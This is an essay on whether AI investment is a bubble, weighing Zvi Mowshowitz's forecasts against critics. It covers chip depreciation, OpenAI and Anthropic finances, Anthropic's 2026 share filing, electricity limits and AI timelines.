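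He added that heavy capital spending, if anything, holds down short-term profits, which makes the ratio look worse than it is. But it can raise short-term profits for the industry as a whole, because when Microsoft buys chips, Nvidia records the whole sale at once while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years. Their combined profits look better while spending is rising than they will when it levels off.

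A very useful product can still earn its seller little money if competitors copy it. Mowshowitz replied that buyers should consider AI's absolute cost. If a model does $100 of work for $1, one that does 10% more is worth another $10, so paying $2 for it is sensible. He counted at least six uses of AI, from taxes to medical questions, that were each worth $1,800 to him. But a lab can charge for that extra quality only until a cheaper rival catches up. In *AI #143*, he wrote that AI companies could fail to make a profit only through overinvestment and an inability to capture value, both of which the critics were predicting.

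### How long chips keep their value

Accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years its owner expects to use it, which they call depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $6,000 a year over five years, or $15,000 a year over two. An owner who assumes too long a life reports too much profit in the early years.

One of Nvidia's early employees made this case in *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post using figures from The Economist. Microsoft and Alphabet had raised the assumed life of their servers from four years to six, and Meta had settled on five and a half. Amazon went from five to six, then back to five for some equipment. Meanwhile, Nvidia had begun announcing a new AI chip every year. Huang had joked that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away," referring to the previous generation of chips.

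The Economist calculated that a three-year life for chips would take $780 billion off the combined value of five big technology companies, and a two-year life $1.6 trillion. Huang's joke, taken literally, would mean that old chips become worthless almost at once, which would cost the companies $4 trillion, or a third of their value. That puts their combined value at about $12 trillion, so a three-year life would cost them 6.5% and a two-year life 13%. Neither loss is close to a 20% fall by itself.

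Mowshowitz called Huang's remark "obviously deeply silly." An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. *Depreciation* applies the same rule but differs from him on demand. Mowshowitz argued that yearly releases bring smaller steps more often rather than faster progress, and that chip factories could not produce vast numbers of better chips within two or three years.

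He then argued that Hoppers could be nearly free by 2028 for only two reasons, neither of which he found plausible. The first was that better chips had become so plentiful that anyone with electricity could have almost unlimited compute. In that case, he thought, investors should forget depreciation and ask whether a "singularity," in which AI advances beyond anything people can follow, was about to begin. The second was that people had found little use for AI.

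The economist Paul Krugman suggests in *The chips are down* that AI may deliver most of its benefits without such intensive computing. Old chips could then lose their value while AI remained very useful. Mowshowitz could reply, as he did to the DeepSeek panic, that cheaper AI may raise total demand for chips.

Scarce electricity could also make a working chip unwanted. If a data center has enough power for only a fixed number of chips, its owner may replace a Hopper that still earns more than its power costs, because a newer model would earn more with the same electricity. The Hopper would then keep its value only where someone had power to spare.

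Mowshowitz's best evidence was the shortage he saw in 2025. He wrote that labs were scrambling for chips and that rents were rising even for older ones. *Depreciation* cites figures that show rents falling instead. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, cost about $50,000 when it came out in late 2024. Its lowest rent fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later that year. Smaller companies caused most of the decline, while the largest cloud providers barely changed their prices, so both accounts may describe part of the market. Whether a B200 was a good purchase depends heavily on how long it lasts. At $2.80 an hour, one that never sits idle brings in $49,000 over two years and about $123,000 over five, before electricity and other costs.

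Mowshowitz also cited Dave Friedman, who had examined the accounting and thought depreciation might embarrass companies but would not bankrupt them. That argument is more convincing for Microsoft than for a company that borrows against its chips, as Lambda did. *Depreciation* gives the example of a hypothetical borrower that defaults after a year. A lender who assumed the chips would last five years would value them at 80% of their purchase price, but a buyer who knew that better chips were coming might offer 20%.

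### Is the talk itself evidence?

Thompson wondered whether something could be a bubble if everybody already knew it was one. Mowshowitz thought so, and gave Bitcoin as an example. He would take it as evidence of a bubble if everyone working in AI said there was one, but not if everyone at the major financial institutions did. In a poll he ran, 42.5% of AI workers and 41.7% of other people saw a bubble, a result he called "somewhat concerning." The poll is weak evidence, because people who answer a newsletter writer's poll aren't a fair sample of either group.

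He also mocked people who talked about a bubble without betting against it. But someone who bets against a stock can be right about its value and still go broke while its price keeps rising. Mowshowitz himself did not want to bet against the startups he expected to fail.

An investor named Charles had gone further, arguing that so many bad arguments for a bubble, and so few good ones, were evidence against it. He had increased his holdings, partly with borrowed money. Mowshowitz would not borrow to invest, but he mostly agreed that the arguments were "remarkably weak" for the amount of talk, and that this should count against a bubble. One of his readers objected that every popular idea, true or false, attracts bad arguments.

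The reader was right, because bad arguments are evidence against a claim only if better ones would have turned up had it been true. In answering Thompson's list, Mowshowitz had at least addressed a serious version of the bubble case. But he agreed with Thompson that revenue was small compared with spending and that the dealing among AI companies was "somewhat suspicious," and those concessions don't fit a remarkably weak case.

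Another reader set aside how AI works and looked at how markets have behaved in the past, which suggested to him that AI stocks were overpriced. But he also thought investors had not grasped how important human-level AI could be, and he ended up unsure. Kedrosky supports the historical case with the example of the railroads. Americans eventually abandoned about half the track laid in the peak years of the mid-19th century, and the overbuilding led to several financial crashes, but by 1900 railroads made up about 60% of the stock market. Each builder had hoped to be one of the few survivors, and Kedrosky hears the same hope from AI companies today.

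Mowshowitz had written that nothing "importantly bearish" happened in the month before the bubble talk began. A third reader pointed out that prices had shot up. Between August 29 and October 15, shares in IREN, a bitcoin miner that had moved into AI data centers, rose 157%, and shares in Micron, a memory chip maker, rose 61%. A rise as fast as IREN's is a good reason to suspect that some buyers had stopped thinking about profits. But IREN is a small company, and its price is weak evidence of whether Nvidia or Alphabet was overvalued.

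### What a crash would do to AI progress

Mowshowitz thought he would probably buy more if prices fell. A fall might be justified if AI was slowing down or if the companies could not keep the profits, but he thought that most of the time it would not be a sign of either. A fall would presumably "slow down progress slightly" but would not have much effect in the end. He expected a crisis to have "at most modest effects on timelines to existentially dangerous ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

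A reader quoted that line back to him and asked how it could be true when the labs depend on raising huge sums for data centers and staff. OpenAI had revenue of about $20 billion a year at the time. A gigawatt of AI computing costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year under a long contract. If OpenAI had spent all its revenue on compute, it could have paid for at most about 2 gigawatts, and it planned 10 with Nvidia alone.

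Google and Meta are in a different position because they can pay for data centers with profits from their other businesses. This point is central to a discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter. One side argues that a burst bubble would slow both hardware and research by ending the rapid growth in investment and probably in the number of people joining the field. The other agrees that AI would slow a lot if spending on compute fell and stayed down, but points out that stocks can crash without spending falling much. *AI stocks could crash* is closer to Mowshowitz's view, predicting only a "modest lengthening" of timelines.

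Even Kedrosky gave a reason to think spending might survive a fall in share prices. He expected investors to punish the first big company to stop building, because they would take it as a sign that the company had dropped out of the race. In the first two months of 2026, shares in the seven largest technology companies fell about 5% and their spending on AI kept rising, but the fall was small and did not cut off the labs' funding. Mowshowitz's "slightly" is plausible for a drop in share prices that leaves Google and Meta building, but much less so for a long credit crisis in which OpenAI could no longer borrow and its richer competitors cut back too.

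## The boom and his forecasts since November 2025

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she wanted the federal government to "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans, meaning taxpayers would repay lenders if OpenAI could not. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she said a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing." Lenders charge more when they fear a default, and nobody knows how long an AI data center will stay useful. At the rates Kahn reported, a startup paying 15% on a $10 billion loan owes $1.5 billion a year in interest, while Microsoft, at 6%, would owe $600 million. A guarantee would move OpenAI's rate toward Microsoft's because taxpayers would bear the risk of default.

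Friar soon withdrew the idea. Altman then said they had been talking about guarantees for American chip factories, not for OpenAI's infrastructure (Evans, 2025). Officials told the press that they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Mowshowitz listened to the clip and did not accept the retraction, writing that week in *AI #141*, "No takesies backsies on this one." He didn't fault OpenAI for seeking a guarantee, since every borrower would like one, but he thought Friar had accidentally told the truth. OpenAI's own letters partly support him. In one from March 2025, quoted by Senator Warren's office (2026), the company asked for tax credits, loans and other help for companies "building AI infrastructure," which covers much more than chip factories. But OpenAI was asking for help for the whole industry,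 which is different from asking taxpayers to guarantee its own debts.

### If OpenAI failed

The Wall Street Journal was already asking whether OpenAI was becoming too big to fail. Mowshowitz thought the effects of a failure would depend on its cause. If OpenAI failed because rivals took its customers, very little would happen, because those rivals would gladly take over the computing power it had ordered. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, agreed, writing in *A tale of two AI capitalisms* that Google could readily step in and no bailout would be required.

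Mowshowitz expected that a collapse of the whole boom would be a serious problem for the world economy. But he thought it would mostly mean that people were poorer than they had believed, and that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would survive comfortably.

That may be right about the five giants, but their balance sheets leave out some of what they owe. Michigan Public (2025) describes a data center in Louisiana for which the investment firm Blue Owl borrowed $27 billion. Meta owns 20% of the venture, uses all of the data center's computing power and makes the lease payments that secure the loan, but the loan does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

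Mowshowitz saw nothing wrong with borrowing to build data centers if the returns looked good, though he added that "borrowing money is how trouble happens." The borrowing has since become very large. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed more than $10 trillion of AI capital spending by the end of the decade. A Chinese summary of the interview, *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* (许), puts his estimate at about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029. Technology companies could pay about $6 trillion of that from their own cash flow and would have to borrow the rest. Much of the loss in a crash would then fall on lenders, whom Mowshowitz did not include in his list of survivors.

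Two weeks after the backstop episode, in *AI #143*, he called the idea that the American economy is a leveraged bet on AI "overblown", arguing that people forget how rich the country is. He also worried that the idea could become self-fulfilling. A month earlier he had credited AI with essentially all of the country's economic growth. The two statements are compatible, because a rich country can survive a year or two without growth, but the later one makes the danger sound much smaller.

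### OpenAI's losses and Nvidia's retreat

Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, and Microsoft's quarterly accounts implied that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion in three months. Mowshowitz called losses at this rate "highly sustainable." OpenAI's value had risen from under $200 billion to over $500 billion in a year, so he thought it could sell $50 billion of new shares annually for quite a while. Each such sale gives new investors about 9% of the company at a valuation of $500 billion, but about 17% at $250 billion. The losses are sustainable only while investors keep the valuation high, and the critics doubted that they would.

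Mowshowitz was equally relaxed about the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had committed to spend, calling the commitment aggressive but expecting OpenAI to be "good for it." Bort (2025), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*, compared that sum with OpenAI's revenue, which was running at $20 billion a year.

Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment was the first large deal to shrink. On February 1, 2026, Huang said it was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time," according to a Bloomberg report reposted by Climateer Investing (2026). Three weeks later, Evans (2026) reported that a $30 billion investment had replaced it. Mowshowitz had warned in September 2025 that the deal wasn't done, and om.co's *OpenAI and the Announcement Economy* (2026) points out that readers could have learned this from the original press release.

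Marcus took Nvidia's retreat as a sign that circular financing was about to collapse, and called it a huge problem for a company losing as much as OpenAI. OpenAI found other money, and by July, according to DSHR's Blog (2026), its last funding round had valued it at around $750 billion, although it had to postpone plans to go public at $1 trillion or more.

The smaller investment does weaken one of Mowshowitz's hopes, that a big stake in OpenAI would make Nvidia care about Chinese competition. At a $750 billion valuation, $30 billion buys 4% of OpenAI. Nvidia would then gain by refusing a chip sale to China only if the sale would cost OpenAI more than $25 for each dollar of profit it brought Nvidia. With the original $100 billion, the threshold was about $6.

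OpenAI's spending plans shrank too. Stargate had announced another site, in Michigan, in the autumn of 2025. But Evans reported that by February OpenAI was telling investors it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. The $1.4 trillion had no date, so the two figures may not conflict, but $600 billion is much easier for OpenAI to pay. In September, *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) put OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion, or about 15 years of revenue at its late 2026 rate. The same comparison gave 70 years in November 2025.

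The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its loss was still larger than its revenue. Investors were still covering the loss, and Mowshowitz has been right for a year that they would.

### What Zitron and Marcus argue

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, has argued since late 2023 that AI is a bubble. In Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, Jon Bateman said he knew no one who had pushed the question as loudly or for as long. In *The OpenAI Bubble*, Zitron traces the spending to one product, ChatGPT. He writes that Nvidia had sold 500,000 of its A100 chips by the end of 2023 only because ChatGPT was growing so quickly, while OpenAI had just $108 million in monthly revenue. Amazon, Meta and Google announced their own supercomputers that year. In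 his account, the buyers were responding to ChatGPT's popularity and to one another, with little profit to go on.

Yves and Marcus (2025), in *Call Your Congresscritters*, present Marcus's warning that AI companies cannot earn an adequate return and will ask taxpayers for a rescue. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) explains why returns might be poor. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models are similar, which pushes down prices, and competitors a few months behind give theirs away.

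DSHR's Blog also warns that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia have counted increases in the value of their AI investments as income. If OpenAI had to sell shares at a lower price, the three companies would have to report losses, which would make a crash worse.

Some of Mowshowitz's replies are about how to judge predictions of a bubble. He wrote that if a critic calls Nvidia a bubble at $50 a share and it rises to $200 and then falls to $100, the critic was still wrong, though a fall to $10 would be different. When Marcus asked what would happen if the bubble deflated and nobody wanted to say so, Mowshowitz approvingly quoted Wildeford's joke that people call rising prices a bubble and falling prices proof that it was one. The joke is a fair criticism of people who predict a crash every month, but it does not answer the argument about substitutes.

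Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by only three and a half months on average. Mowshowitz thought this mostly showed that Epoch's index was poor. An investor at the venture capital firm a16z reported that 70% to 80% of the startups pitching to it used closed models. Mowshowitz also cited the researcher Gavin Leech, who noted that Chinese models are cheap per token (the small unit of text that labs charge for) but may need more tokens to do the same job. A model with a fifth of the price per token costs 20% more for the same job if it uses six times as many tokens. Yet Mowshowitz conceded that releasing open models is a good way to "destroy everyone's profits," and he expected open models to reach Claude's late 2025 level during 2026.

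### Revenue against the projections

In November 2025, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's projections of tenfold revenue growth over three years "outright timid." He again suspected both Anthropic and OpenAI of publishing low figures on purpose.

Anthropic's revenue growth has vindicated him. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the filing, gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Fortune reported about $17 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will take in about $50 billion in 2026, nearly eleven times its 2025 revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was well above OpenAI's, so AI spending no longer depends on the popularity of one product, as Zitron says it did in 2023.

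OpenAI's result is less clear. Altman had predicted $100 billion of revenue in 2027. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion and had barely moved in two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly. If growth is steady from there, annualized revenue would have to reach about three and a half times its current level by the end of 2027 for the year's total to reach $100 billion. That is possible, since OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled in a year, but it would require faster growth than the company has had so far.

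Mowshowitz had also said that the biggest risk to Anthropic's projections was that its models might fall behind competitors'. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he thought that this had begun to happen. By his figures, revenue grew "only" 45% in the third quarter, after customers disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Even growth of 45% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, but such a quick slowdown after a few disappointing releases suggests that customers can switch easily. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, adds that about 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, which exposes Anthropic to falling token prices.

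### Is Anthropic profitable?

Mowshowitz says it is, but Ro (2026), in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and 'existential risks to humanity'*, disagrees, citing an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year.

Mowshowitz is right to dismiss the larger loss. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it had paid out no money. He points instead to positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, and to the $131 billion that Anthropic still held of the $141 billion it had raised.

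The operating loss is harder to dismiss. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, which did not cover its first-quarter loss, and it lost another $567 million in the third. Fortune reported that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The 11% margin that Mowshowitz quotes for the third quarter is adjusted to exclude some costs. Kedrosky notes that Anthropic also earned $1.1 billion in interest during the first half, more than its operating loss. That interest will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash. "Close to breaking even" would be more accurate than "profitable," though even that is remarkable for a company growing this fast.

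### Valuations and share prices

Before the sale, investors expected Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Ro. That is 22 to 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In October 2025, Mowshowitz defended technology stock prices of about 28 times next year's profit. With a 30% profit margin, Anthropic would need about $180 billion to $240 billion in annual revenue to match that ratio, roughly three times its current pace. At its second-quarter operating margin of 8%, it would need $670 billion to $890 billion.

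Gruber (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the offering makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because the lower revenue range requires only about another year of fast growth and good margins, though the higher range would require Anthropic to become larger than almost any company in history.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for valuing companies, expected investors to do little of this arithmetic. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), he recalls arguing that they would price the labs on measures such as annualized revenue instead of estimating their future cash flows. If so, Mowshowitz cannot infer from the price alone that Anthropic's future profits justify it. Mowshowitz also has doubts about investors. In 2025 he answered critics of the circular deals by saying that the stock market was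 smarter than that, but two months later, when Oracle's shares had lost all they had gained from its OpenAI deal, he thought it looked like "traders being dumb." In *AI #197* (December 3, 2026), he summarized the money section as "Wall Street are, in some ways, not serious people."

He gave the Nasdaq a 25% chance of a 20% fall lasting six months, and that forecast remains open. No such fall seems to have happened in the first year, and in October 2026 Damodaran still described the market as intact despite rising interest rates.

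Then, in November, Huang resigned from Nvidia amid allegations about his conduct. The market fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate him, according to *AI #196* (2026). By early December that fall was only weeks old, far short of six months. The administration had refused to backstop AI companies by guaranteeing their debts, but Trump's intervention gives investors some reason to expect help the next time AI shares fall.

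### Electricity and old chips

Huang had said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, partly because it has more electrical power. Mowshowitz agreed about the power, but called the remark the strongest argument yet against selling Nvidia's chips to China. He thought electricity would become America's biggest weakness in AI unless regulators made it easier to build power plants. Trump had praised companies for generating their own electricity, but Mowshowitz thought such makeshift arrangements could only postpone the problem. He complained that American companies could build a huge data center within two years, but almost nothing else.

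He also expected AI to strengthen local opposition to building. In *AI #143* he discussed a service that writes planning objections in minutes. Local governments have to consider every objection, so he guessed that even less would get built in the short term. He was writing about office conversions and home extensions, but data centers and power plants often need local approval too.

A lack of power has not yet stopped the largest labs. According to 许, Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. This doesn't refute Mowshowitz, because they might have built more with better access to electricity.

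Patel's figures also help test the forecast that old chips would keep much of their value. Computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and owners used to rent it out for about $13 million. They now ask the labs for $25 million to $50 million. But these prices are for new capacity, and the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If customers pay only for the work done, a megawatt of the older chips should bring in $5 million to $17 million a year.

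That range could mean a heavy loss of value or a modest gain. But a megawatt of electricity costs only about $700,000 a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, so Hoppers would be far from worthless even at the bottom of the range. Mowshowitz's claim that they would not be nearly free by 2028 looks safe for now.

### Timelines

In November 2025, Mowshowitz thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive within 20 years and had a strong chance of arriving within 10. He wrote that he believes technology companies when they announce what they intend to build, but not when they announce timelines and budgets. Anthropic was still predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, and he expected that prediction to "look foolish."

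A year later he was much closer to it. In *AI #195* (2026), published on the day of Anthropic's share sale, he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, though he added that they might not. Two weeks earlier, in *AI #193* (2026), he had called one sentence in Anthropic's amended filing "highly scary." In it, the company warned that it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models.

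Mowshowitz connects the spending to these dates in his reading of the filing. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and thought it would need more. Patel reportedly says the labs now use most of their new computing power for their own research, because they expect research to pay better than selling tokens. If Patel is right, serving customers limits training less than it seemed to in 2025, and more of the spending goes directly into making AI advance faster.

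Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and revenue that nearly covers its costs, so it could keep its researchers working through a long fall in share prices. This fits Mowshowitz's view that a crash would slow AI progress only slightly. But the cash would cover only about a sixth of Anthropic's compute commitments, and OpenAI still needs investors to fund about half of its spending.
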